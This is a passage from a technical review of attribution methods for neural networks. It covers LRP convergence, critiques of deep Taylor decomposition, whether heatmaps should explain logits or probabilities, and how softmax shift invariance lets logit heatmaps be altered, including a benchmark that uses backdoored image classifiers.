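Two tests used SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. The first compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class. The $z^+$ rule and the other converging methods scored very close to 1, while the rest scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The second test replaced the trained weights of VGG-16 with random ones, starting from the last layer. The converging methods still produced heatmaps much like the originals after some convolutional layers had random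 weights.

Two unrelated noisy heatmaps also have a low SSIM, so a low score in these tests doesn't show that a method explains the class well. A score near 1 is more informative, because it means the explanation barely changed when the network's output did.

In a third test, Sixt and colleagues used cosine similarity instead of SSIM. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They passed pairs of random relevance vectors back from a late layer and compared the results. For the $z^+$ rule, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in a network with only six layers. Every method they tested converged to at least 0.99 except the basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, which explains how the output differs from its value at a reference input.

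Allowing some negative relevance is not enough to prevent the collapse. The alpha-beta rule with the common setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ still converged. With $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = -4$ it converged less on VGG-16, but the heatmaps were noisier. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, it converged too.

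They suggest that few people had noticed the problem because standard image datasets mostly show one object per picture. They also accept that the problem may do little harm in some uses, such as finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where local low-level features may be enough.

### Objections to the Taylor argument

The $z^+$ rule would cause the collapse no matter how one justified it. Sixt and Landgraf ask instead whether the Taylor argument justifies any particular rule, including rules that allow negative relevance.

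Their first objection concerns where root points may lie. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, so a first-order expansion is exact if the root point lies in the same region as the input. If the root point lies in another region, the slopes can be different and the error has no limit. For example, the earlier function $f(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, x-1)$ equals 5 at $x = 3$. The input's region is $x > 1$, where the function is $2x - 1$ and never falls below 1. This region contains no root, so a valid expansion leaves at least 1 of the 5 unassigned.

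Expanding each neuron separately solves this in a network with one hidden layer. The first neuron has a root at 0 and the second at 1, and their relevances of 3 and 2 add up to 5. In deeper networks, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the regions where root points are permitted. At a valid root point for one layer, the rest of the network, up to the explained logit, must have the same slopes as at the actual input. The training-free version of deep Taylor decomposition does not check this.

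They measured how often the condition fails in the small random network mentioned earlier, which had ten inputs and ten neurons per layer. For each of the 1,000 inputs, all of which gave an output above 0.1, they compared the network's slopes at the root points with its slopes at the input. These are the results for the gamma rule with $\gamma = 1$:

| Check on the root points | Expected | Found |
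|---|---|---|
| Same slopes as at the input | 100% | 38.70% |
| Same network output as at the input | 0% | 13.85% |

The other rules tested (the basic, $w^2$ and $z^+$ rules) also fell below 100% on the first check. Two points can have equal slopes without being in the same region, so 38.70% is an upper limit on the share of valid root points. This result disproves a general guarantee, but it doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in practice, because the network was untrained.

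Suppose that all root points do lie in the right regions. The result then depends on whether they move when the input changes slightly. If they stay fixed, Sixt and Landgraf prove that the whole layer-by-layer procedure reduces to

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

where $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of slopes at the input and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. With a blank reference point that has no relevance, this is gradient times input. Montavon and colleagues introduced deep Taylor decomposition partly to get something more stable than the gradient, so this is an awkward special case.

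If the root points do move with the input, the relevances also depend on how they move. Suppose a hidden neuron has activation $a$, and its relevance is $R(a) = a - \tilde{a}(a)$, where the reference point is

$$\tilde{a}(a) = 0.5 + k\,(a - 2)$$

At $a = 2$, the reference point is 0.5 and the relevance is 1.5, whatever the value of $k$. But the expansion in the layer below uses the slope of the relevance, which is $1 - k$. With $k = 0$ the slope is 1, and with $k = 3$ it is −2, which reverses the signs in the layer below if the reference point there stays the same. The theory has no rule for choosing $k$. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one could justify any explanation by choosing suitable root points.

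By contrast, Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players, are the only solution that meets four stated axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable result. Keeping biases at zero or below doesn't settle the choice of root point either, since a blank input can still be unusable, as in the earlier example with a bias of −1.

This removes one reason for trusting heatmaps in general, though it doesn't prove that a particular heatmap is wrong. As an example of that reasoning, Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 review that calls LRP trustworthy and robust because of its theoretical underpinning.

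### The right object, but not the right answer

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) tests explanations on a task where the relevant pixels are known. A network sees a computer-generated scene of 3 to 10 simple objects and answers a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The background contains no useful information. In 39,761 of the questions, exactly one object matters, so a good heatmap should put most of its relevance on that object. Another 100,000 questions involve counting or comparing several objects.

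They prefer this to randomization tests, which judge an explanation on a network that nobody intends to use. They also argue that similar heatmaps for different classes are unsurprising in image classification, because the network detects the same features whatever the class and separates the classes only in its last layer. That is a fair point, but it can't be the whole explanation, because other methods produced clearly different heatmaps for different classes on the same networks in Sixt and colleagues' tests.

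According to Sixt and Landgraf, the 2022 version of the benchmark paper found that $z^+$ heatmaps matched the target objects very well. It suggested that the collapse might matter only in networks with very many layers.

To check this, Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network, which reached 93.47% accuracy, compared with 93.3% in the original study. They then compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for a wrong answer of the same type, such as "cube" instead of "sphere". In the examples they show, the two heatmaps looked the same. When they changed the question instead, the heatmaps highlighted other objects, and about ten times as many pixels changed by nearly the full range as when they changed the answer.

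This network divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid, forms all 4,096 pairs of grid locations, and attaches a numerical summary of the question to each pair. The question therefore affects the activations in the layers that follow, and the heatmap depends on the question because the $z^+$ shares depend on those activations. The network chooses between "sphere" and "cube" in later layers, which have almost no influence on the heatmap. If someone retrained the last layers to answer "cube" for every sphere, the heatmap would stay almost the same.

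Both groups' results can therefore be correct. The $z^+$ rule can show where in the image the network got its information without showing why it gave one answer rather than another. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that the heatmaps from this family of methods represent the input information used in a decision and are not scores for the inputs. That may be enough for a user who only wants to know whether the network used the tumor or a label in the corner of the scan, but it doesn't help someone who asks why the network classified the scan as malignant rather than benign.

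### Composite rules

A common remedy is a composite rule, which uses different propagation rules in different parts of the network. One version applies the basic rule to the fully connected layers near the output, where the classes separate, and the $z^+$ rule or another alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. Sixt and Landgraf accept that this restores the heatmaps' sensitivity to the class.

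In the two-neuron example, suppose the basic rule gives the last layer the columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), and the other two layers keep their $z^+$ matrices. The heatmaps become (0.57, 0.43) for class A and (0.33, 0.67) for class B. The gap between them is 0.24 instead of 0.084, so the classes are easier to tell apart. But the two $z^+$ layers still multiply the gap by 0.12, as before, and adding more $z^+$ layers would shrink it further.

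Sixt and colleagues found the same limit in real networks. When they randomized the weights of VGG-16, the composite heatmaps changed mostly by growing stronger or weaker in different areas, while the details within each area stayed the same. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid, the layers above it can do little more than strengthen or weaken 64 patches of the heatmap. They can shift the emphasis from a dog to a cat elsewhere in the picture, but they can't highlight different details of the same animal.

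The remedy worked less well on ResNet-50, which averages over all locations right before its single fully connected layer. The basic rule therefore covers only one layer, and the last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few 3 × 3 filters can mix information from the whole image. Contrastive rules, which subtract the relevance of competing classes, also increase class sensitivity, but according to Sixt and colleagues they do not change the convergence in the lower layers.

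### Judging the rules by their results

One can also defend the rules without the Taylor argument, by testing how well their heatmaps predict the network's behavior. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025) take this approach in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*. They cite LRP's good results on several kinds of networks, acknowledge that the reasons for them are poorly understood, and treat the rules as modified gradients.

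Their main results limit how large the relevances can become. If the output starts with a relevance of 1, the $z^+$ rule keeps every relevance between 0 and 1 at any depth. For the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1 + b$ and $\beta = -b$, where $b > 0$, the relevances in a network of $n$ layers span a range of at most

$$2^{n-1}(1+2b)(1+b)^{n-1}$$

Neither limit depends on the size of the weights, whereas the corresponding limit for the gradient is a product of the weight norms of all the layers. Binder and colleagues argue that this explains why randomizing the weights changes LRP's output so little. It seems at most part of the explanation, because the limits apply to the size of the relevances and not to which pixels receive them. Two heatmaps with values between 0 and 1 can still be completely different. Allowing negative relevance also makes the limit very loose. With $b = 1$ and 16 layers,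 it is about 3.2 billion.

Their experiments measured how quickly heatmaps stabilize when averaged over 25 to 100 altered copies of an image. They compared two independent averages for each of 1,000 ImageNet images. The typical distance between the averages was 447 to about 78,000 times larger for squared gradients than for the $z^+$ rule, depending on the network and the alterations. After they scaled all averages to the same length, the distance was only 2.1 to 5.1 times larger, so most of the $z^+$ rule's advantage came from the scale of the numbers. Some of the rest could come from the collapse, since a heatmap that barely responds to the upper layers should be stable.

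Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, treat stability and class sensitivity as two goals that conflict. They study the gamma rule, which ranges between the basic rule at $\gamma = 0$ and the $z^+$ rule as $\gamma$ grows:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} \bigl(z_{i'j} + \gamma z_{i'j}^+\bigr)}\,R_j$$

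The table shows this rule applied to the earlier neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.9. The last column describes the heatmaps that Maess and colleagues obtained on VGG-16 with the same $\gamma$.

| $\gamma$ | Share of +10 | Share of −9.9 | Heatmaps on VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 67 | −66 | noisy, but specific to the class |
| 0.04 | 20.8 | −19.8 | little noise and still specific |
| 0.3 | 4.2 | −3.2 | no visible noise, but much less specific |

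Even at $\gamma = 0.3$, the neuron passes on a good deal of negative relevance, so class sensitivity can fall long before every relevance is positive. Maess and colleagues judged the balance between noise and class sensitivity by the singular values of the matrix that distributes the outputs among the inputs, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies different patterns of output. A large first value means the heatmap can amplify noise. If the first value is far larger than the others, the matrix is close to rank one. Their combined score was highest at $\gamma = 0.04$ on both ImageNet and handwritten digits.

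Pixel-flipping, the most common performance test, gave a different result. It removes the pixels with the highest relevance first and measures how quickly the class score falls. On ImageNet, $\gamma = 0.3$ scored best, although the heatmaps had lost much of their class sensitivity at that setting. On the digits, 0.07 scored best. In the supplement to the 2026 version of their paper, Binder and colleagues also found that pixel-flipping results got worse when $\gamma$ was too low or when the alpha-beta rule gave too much weight to negative contributions.

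This is not surprising for pictures with one main object. Removing the object lowers the score for the correct class, so a heatmap that marked the same object for every class could still do well at pixel-flipping. On such pictures, the test can show that a rule finds pixels that matter to the network, but it is a poor test of whether the heatmap is specific to the class it is supposed to explain.

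## Should one explain the logit or the probability?

One can make a heatmap depend more on the class by changing either the propagation rule or the function being explained. Changing the function works with any attribution method. For a softmax classifier, this function is usually the logit or the probability, and the gradient of the softmax shows how their heatmaps differ.

### The gradient of a class probability

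Lerma and Lucas differentiate the softmax to find how the probability of class $c$ responds to each logit:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = p_c(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_k} = -p_c\,p_k \quad (k \neq c)$$

Raising a class's own logit raises its probability. Raising another class's logit lowers it, and lowers it more if that other class is already likely. An input feature usually affects several logits at once, and adding up its effects gives the slope formula used earlier for the blank input. Since the probabilities add to one, that formula can be rewritten as a comparison with each of the other classes:

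$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k)$$

So a feature raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than it raises the other logits on average, with more probable classes given more weight. *ECSEL* (2026), which builds classifiers from readable equations, derives the same condition for proportional changes in a feature.

In the toy classifier, the slopes of the logits are (1, 1, 0) for class A, (0, 1, 0) for B and (0, 1, −1) for C. Subtracting B's slopes from A's gives (1, 0, 0), with a weight of 0.245. Subtracting C's slopes from A's gives (1, 0, 1), with a weight of 0.090. The weighted sum is (0.335, 0, 0.090), and multiplying it by the probability of A, 0.665, gives (0.223, 0, 0.060). All three features equal 1, so gradient times input gives the same result.

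The log-probability and the log-odds are functions of the probability, so their gradients follow directly:

$$\nabla \log p_c = \frac{\nabla p_c}{p_c}, \qquad \nabla \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \frac{\nabla p_c}{p_c(1-p_c)}$$

| Explained function for class A | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.223 | 0 | 0.060 |
| Log-probability | 0.335 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 0 | 0.269 |

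At any single input, the last three gradients are positive multiples of one another, so here $x_3$ gets 0.269 times as much as $x_1$ in all three, and only the logit gives a different pattern.

An informal test by Lerma and Lucas fits this. They compared heatmaps for the probability and the log-probability on the image network VGG19. With Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at one input, they could barely see a difference. With RSI Grad-CAM, which collects gradients from a series of inputs between a baseline and the real image, the heatmaps differed.

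### When saturation matters

The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99 and about 0.00005 at 0.99995. A confident prediction therefore has a very faint probability heatmap. But software normally rescales a heatmap before displaying it. This removes the factor, so the user sees the same picture as for the log-odds. For a single heatmap, saturation is therefore a weaker objection to explaining the probability than it seems.

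Explaining the probability can still cause numerical trouble. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives the example of a photograph that ResNet-18 classified as an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. Grad-CAM highlighted the axolotl when it explained the logit but failed when it explained the probability. With exact arithmetic, rescaling should have restored the heatmap. But in the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use, $1 - 10^{-15}$ rounds to 1, so the computed value of $1-p_c$ is zero, which is probably why the method failed. Computing the log-odds directly from the logits avoids the problem, because the slope of the log-odds with respect to the target logit is always 1.

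*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method for tracing a language model's output to its components, explains logits for a similar reason. Deep Taylor decomposition passes relevance through the gradient of the softmax, which almost vanishes when the model is confident about the next token. The paper mentions temperature scaling as a possible remedy, which would strengthen the gradient but also change the pattern of attributions, since flatter probabilities give unlikely competitors more weight. In the toy classifier, $T = 2$ raises the attribution of $x_3$ from 0.269 to 0.378 times that of $x_1$.

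Saturation matters more when a method combines gradients from several inputs, because the factor then differs from input to input. Suppose all features of the toy classifier equal 10, so that the logits are (20, 10, 0), and Integrated Gradients is applied along a straight line from the blank input. The attributions are (0.535, 0, 0.132) for the probability of A and (10, 0, 0.693) for its log-odds. Feature $x_3$ therefore gets 25% as much as $x_1$ for the probability, but only 7% for the log-odds. It matters only near the start of the path, while class C still has some probability. Most of the rise in the probability of A also happens there, whereas the log-odds keep growing with $x_1$ to the end.

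Comparing different training examples raises the same issue. Etmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Relevance Regularization*, trained a network to distinguish breast from ovarian cancer using mass spectra, which record how much of each molecule a tissue sample contains. To stop the network from relying on laboratory artifacts, they added a penalty for spreading relevance, computed as gradient times input, over many parts of the spectrum. If they had used the probability, an example at 0.5 would have received about 25 times as much weight as one at 0.99. They used the logit because they wanted to give more weight to examples the network already classified well, where it can be more selective.

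Penalizing the log-odds would also have removed the unwanted factor. When only one logit is penalized, a two-class network can in principle reduce the penalty by moving its evidence into the other logit, without changing any probability. That move would not reduce a penalty on the log-odds.

In data attribution, which traces a language model's answer back to its training documents, a method adds up gradients over the tokens of a document. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* points out that the usual training loss multiplies each token's signal by $1-p_c$. A token that the model predicted with probability 0.99 therefore counts for a hundredth as much as it would under the log-odds.

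### Arguments for each output

Most gradient-based methods explain logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, list several that do, including Grad-CAM and the saliency maps of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013). The DeepLIFT paper also recommends explaining the layer before the softmax, and *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) does this when it uses DeepLIFT to find the image features that support a class.

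Besides avoiding saturation, logits have the advantage of concerning only one class. A probability can rise because another class has become less likely, which is how $x_3$ gets its attribution in the toy classifier. Someone who wants to know which parts of a picture look like a cat may not want a heatmap that also marks the parts that make it look less like a truck.

Lerma and Lucas argue for probabilities, mainly because training depends on them. If $c$ is the correct class, the loss is $L = -\log p_c$. It follows that $p_c = e^{-L}$ and

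$$\nabla p_c = -p_c\,\nabla L$$

The gradient of this one probability therefore captures a feature's whole effect on the loss. The loss depends on all the logits, so the gradient of just one leaves out part of that effect. Lerma and Lucas add that treating the logits as the real output would require a loss with target values for the logits. The closest they know of is the common "softmax cross-entropy with logits" loss, which takes logits as input but applies the softmax internally.

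This argument also supports the log-probability and the log-odds, since their gradients at any one input have the same pattern as the probability's. The main choice is therefore between a single logit and some function of the probabilities. The choice of function matters only for methods that combine or compare several inputs.

Lerma and Lucas also make the stronger claim that Integrated Gradients has to use probabilities because it would otherwise no longer be "model-agnostic". This is wrong about what the method can compute, since Integrated Gradients works on any function with suitable gradients. In the toy classifier with all features equal to 1, its attributions for the logit of A are (1, 1, 0), which add up to the full change of 2. Its attributions for the probability of A are (0.241, 0, 0.091), which add up to the change from 0.333 to 0.665.

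The claim makes more sense as a point about consistency. Integrated Gradients is supposed to give the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Two networks can have identical probabilities but different logits, and their attributions will then match for the probabilities but not for the logits. This breaks the rule only if one regards the probabilities as the function. In that case one should not explain a logit, but could still explain the log-odds. The paper concludes more mildly that path methods like this one may give more robust results with probabilities.

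Contributions that add up exactly on the probability scale can be useful in their own right. *IG-Lens* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients with the softmax inside the path, which divides the change in a token's probability exactly among a language model's layers. Methods that read contributions directly from the logits can't do this, because the softmax is nonlinear.

### Changing the heatmap without changing any prediction

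Softmax is shift-invariant, so adding any function of the input, $g(x)$, to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret show that this addition changes each logit's gradient by $\nabla g$ but does not change the gradient of the loss. Since $g$ can be any function, the gradient heatmap of a single logit is arbitrary.

For example, adding $10x_3$ to every logit of the toy classifier changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (12, 11, 10). Gradient times input for the logit of A changes from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 10), so $x_3$, which had no attribution, now has most of it. The probabilities stay the same for every input, and so do the heatmaps for the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds.

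In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas modified a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top-left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit, which left the probabilities unchanged. They then used Grad-CAM to locate a soccer ball, a maze and a dog. The heatmaps computed from the logits marked the top-left corner of the picture, while those computed from the probabilities still marked the right places.

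More training would not remove the change, because the added term has no effect on the loss. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone could upload such a network to a public repository to undermine trust in it, and that users would have trouble noticing because the predictions are unchanged. Users could detect the change by comparing the logits or the network's structure with the original, but only if they have an original they can trust.

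Heatmaps based on probabilities can still be manipulated in some ways. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a tiny, very rapid ripple to the loss, which changes its value by no more than the ripple's height but can change the loss's slopes enormously. This alters the network's outputs a little, whereas adding $g$ to the logits leaves the probabilities exactly the same.

### Do unaltered networks have a common shift?

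Lerma and Lucas think that the problem might also arise by accident, because training doesn't prevent it. But training doesn't encourage it either. The last layer usually computes each logit as $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$, where $h$ is the list of features in the last hidden layer. The part that all logits share is their average, which depends on the average weight vector $\bar{w}$. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_c$ is

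$$(p_c - t_c)\,h$$

where $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both $p_c$ and $t_c$ add up to one over the classes, so these gradients add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes $\bar{w}$. It keeps its random starting value, unless the training includes weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, which shrinks it.

With 1,000 classes, the average of the independent random starting vectors is about 1/32 as long as a typical one. Ordinary training should therefore seldom produce anything like the shift that Lerma and Lucas built into VGG19. However, some popular optimizers rescale the step for each weight separately, so the steps no longer cancel exactly. Even a small, fixed $\bar{w}$ also produces a shift that varies with the input, because $h$ does.

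Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, found such a shift in networks that nobody had altered. They trained an image generator to reconstruct pictures from the logits of ImageNet classifiers, then added the same number to all the logits. For a robust ResNet-152, trained to resist adversarial attacks, this mainly changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstructions. The effect was much weaker for a standard ResNet-152.

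Teterwak and colleagues also tested this in the other direction by changing the brightness or sharpness of real images and measuring the common shift in the logits. The shift closely followed brightness in the robust network but only weakly in the standard one. Sharpness affected the shift in both networks, but far more in the robust one. They conclude that the link must be a by-product of how training works, since the loss does not explain it.

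The shifts used in the reconstructions seem small, at up to 0.3 for the robust network and 0.1 for the standard one. Larger shifts made the standard network's reconstructions lose meaningful content. The distances reported for the standard network imply that a single logit typically differed from its class average by about 1.3, which is much larger than these shifts. So a logit heatmap of an ordinary network probably contains some irrelevant information about brightness or sharpness, but there is little reason to think it usually dominates the heatmap.

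Logit heatmaps for different classes can also share features that affect only some classes. A furry ear may raise the logits of a hundred dog breeds and lower those of vehicles, leaving the average over all classes unchanged. If the likely classes are all dogs, the ear will be prominent in the logit heatmap for "beagle" but mostly cancel out in the probability heatmap. In practice, this probably accounts for more of the difference between logit and probability heatmaps than any shift common to every class.

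Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients usually look sensible if they could be anything. They hypothesize that a classifier's logits also describe, roughly, what images of each class look like. One can treat $e^{z_c}$ as proportional to the joint probability density of the image and class $c$. The logit's gradient then shows what would make the image more typical of the class, rather than what distinguishes the class from others.

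To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 in three ways. The first, score-matching, pushed the image distribution implied by the logits towards the real one. The second pushed it away from the real one, and the third penalized large gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least relevant and measured how much accuracy the network kept. Score-matching and the gradient penalty gave the best results, and the second method gave the worst.

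In a second experiment, Srinivas and Fleuret explained the ordinary network with gradients from each of the four networks. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalized networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This supports the idea that logit gradients partly show what objects look like in general. But the gradient penalty worked as well as score-matching without modelling the images directly, so smoother gradients alone may explain the improvement. They advise against using logit gradients to explain classifiers at all.

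### Comparisons on image networks

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared explanations of the logit and the probability on networks where they knew which pixels caused the prediction. They trained image classifiers with a backdoor, so that a particular pattern, the trigger, made the network choose a wrong class. They then explained that wrong prediction and replaced the pixels ranked highest by the explanation with those from the original image. If the explanation was right, this removed the trigger and the attack failed.

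The best output depended on the method:

- Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which build coarse heatmaps from deep layers, did better with probabilities.
- Integrated Gradients and three related path methods did better with logits.
- Methods that use gradients at the input varied when judged by whether the attack still worked, but located the trigger better with logits.

Lerma and Lucas had recommended almost the reverse, with logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for path methods. They reasoned that Grad-CAM suffers from vanishing gradients, while path methods can collect the missing signal elsewhere along the path.

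A result on path methods also favors explaining the probability. The method in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) normally explains probabilities. Switching to logits lowered its score on a pixel-replacement test in all nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers, by 0.129 on average, though the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The paper suggests that saturated logits cause vanishing or unstable gradients, but saturation occurs in the softmax, not the logits. More plausibly, the probability works better because it gives most weight to the part of the path where the network makes its decision and cancels evidence shared with competing classes.

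For Grad-CAM, Cai proves that the probability heatmap is a weighted sum of differences between logit heatmaps. If $E_c$ is the logit heatmap for class $c$ before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the probability heatmap is

$$p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

The probability heatmap has the same form as the probability's gradient because Grad-CAM is linear in the gradients before its final ReLU. One of Cai's pictures shows a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The logit heatmap for "tiger cat" also marks the dog, but the probability heatmap doesn't, because it subtracts the heatmap for "boxer".

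Logits nevertheless did slightly better in Cai's test of Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, which covered all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Cai also tested ReST, the sum of the logit and the log-probability. Every column in the table measures changes in the class probability.

| Explained function | Average drop when only the marked area remains (lower is better) | Images where the probability rises instead | Average drop when the marked area is removed |
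|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 30.2% | 23.7% | 42.2% |
| Probability | 32.6% | 21.4% | 38.9% |
| ReST | 18.7% | 33.9% | 51.9% |

Two things could help explain why logit heatmaps predict changes in the probability better than probability heatmaps do. First, numerical problems spoil the probability heatmap for images like the axolotl. Second, most ImageNet pictures show one main object, and if only the details that separate a beagle from other hounds remain visible, the network may no longer recognize a dog. In Yang and colleagues' pictures, by contrast, the trigger competes with an object of another class, so subtracting that class's heatmap should help.

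ReST's large lead is harder to interpret because its heatmaps were larger overall than the logit heatmaps (a complexity score of 38.7 against 27.6), and keeping or removing more of an image tends to improve all three measures. Cai warns that a heatmap marking nearly every pixel equally would score almost perfectly on some of these measures. ReST also contains the raw logit, so it is not shift-invariant. In the toy classifier, its gradient is (1.335, 1, 0.090), which again gives a large attribution to $x_2$, which has no effect on any probability.

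Yang and colleagues report that the difference between logits and probabilities shrank as the number of classes grew. They attribute this to the softmax spreading probability more evenly over many classes. This explanation seems doubtful for backdoored networks, which are usually very confident. Another possible explanation is that the heatmaps of the competing classes average out when there are more of them, which leaves less to subtract. The evidence comes from only three datasets, which also differ in image size and content, so something other than the number of classes may be responsible.

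The cat-and-dog example and the backdoor results suggest that explaining the probability helps Grad-CAM when several classes compete in one picture. The results for path methods conflict, so these tests don't show that one output is better for every method.

### Choosing the output for a deletion test

A deletion test also has to track an output while it removes features, and the choice of output can change the result. Suppose that removing an image patch changes the logits of classes A, B and C from (2, 1, 0) to (1, −1, −2). The logit of A falls by 1, which suggests that the patch supported A. But the probability of A rises from 0.665 to 0.844, because the other logits fall further.

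Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend tracking the probability or the accuracy. They interpret a change in the logit as a measure of how much less typical of the class the altered image is, so a test that tracks logits evaluates the network's implicit model of the class rather than its decisions. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, however, the results were consistent whether they measured changes in logits or in probabilities, so the problem may be minor for ordinary image networks.

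*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026), which tests explanations of language models, also tracks the probability, because a change in one token's logit may mostly reflect a shift in the logits of the whole vocabulary. The test used 300 sentences in which the model's top prediction, the target token, was a word with a probability of at least 0.1. Without this filter, two thirds of the targets would have been line breaks and punctuation, which become more likely as the test destroys the context. Removing the most important words would then raise the tracked probability, and a good explanation would appear to fail.

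Deleting a feature compares two inputs, so saturation is a problem again if one tracks the probability. In the example of two redundant cues from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, removing one cue barely lowers the probability, so a deletion test would rate that cue as nearly irrelevant until the other is removed too. The log-odds would fall as soon as the first cue was removed, and would still be unaffected by any shift common to all the logits.

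## How can an explanation take the competing classes into account?

A feature can raise the logit of a class and still lower its softmax probability. Suppose stripes add 1 to a network's logit for "horse" and 3 to its logit for "zebra". A heatmap of the horse logit will mark the stripes in red, as evidence for "horse", even though painting over them would raise the probability of "horse".

In an example from *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022), a network that recognizes bird species was given a photograph of a black-footed albatross. It assigned a probability of 0.731 to "northern fulmar" and only 0.221 to the right species. Grad-CAM, applied to the logits, marked the bird itself for both species. Wang and Wang then blurred the pixels that counted against "albatross" in the albatross heatmap, which should have raised that class's probability. The probability instead fell below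 0.05, because most of the bird's features supported both species and supported the fulmar more. With a heatmap that took the other species into account, the same procedure raised the probability of "albatross" to 0.835.

### The log-odds as a soft minimum

Write $d_k = z_c - z_k$ for the lead of class $c$ over rival $k$. The formula for the log-odds then becomes

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{k\neq c} e^{z_k} = -\log\sum_{k\neq c} e^{-d_k}$$

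The expression on the right is a **soft minimum** of the leads, because the smallest lead contributes the largest exponential to the sum. In the toy classifier, class A leads B by 1 and C by 2, and the soft minimum is 0.687. With several rivals, the soft minimum is always below the smallest lead, but by no more than the logarithm of the number of rivals, which is 0.693 here and about 6.9 with a thousand classes. A large lead over one rival therefore can't make up for a large deficit against another.

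If the lead over rival $k$ grows slightly, the log-odds grow by $\alpha_k$ times as much, where

$$\alpha_k = \frac{e^{-d_k}}{\sum_{j\neq c} e^{-d_j}} = \frac{p_k}{1-p_c}$$

This weight is the competing class's share of the total probability assigned to classes other than $c$. In the toy classifier, it is 0.731 for B and 0.269 for C.

LRP can't pass relevance through the softmax with its usual rules. Samek and colleagues describe a solution that they credit to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. One replaces the softmax with two layers that compute the log-odds of the chosen class:

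$$d_k = (w_c - w_k)\cdot h + (b_c - b_k), \qquad \log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = \operatorname*{smin}_{k\neq c}\, d_k$$

Here $h$ is the last hidden layer, $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights and bias of class $k$, and smin is the soft minimum. The $d_k$ form a linear layer with one neuron per competing class, and the soft minimum pools them. All the weights come from the trained network, so this requires no retraining. Samek and colleagues call this rewriting "neuralization".

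Their example is a photograph of a train, explained for the class "passenger car". When they apply LRP to the logit, both the passenger car and the locomotive contribute positively. When they apply it to the log-odds, the locomotive contributes negatively (shown in blue), because it supports the class "locomotive" and so lowers the probability of "passenger car". This is a single picture, but it shows that the locomotive can count for or against the same class depending on which function is explained.

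### Where does the rest of the log-odds go?

For the log-odds of class A in the toy classifier, gradient times input gives (1, 0, 0.269). These attributions add up to 1.269, although the log-odds are only 0.687. The toy classifier has no biases that could absorb the difference of 0.582. It comes from the soft minimum itself, which satisfies

$$\operatorname*{smin}_{k\neq c}\, d_k = \sum_{k\neq c} \alpha_k d_k - H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_{k\neq c} \alpha_k \log \alpha_k$$

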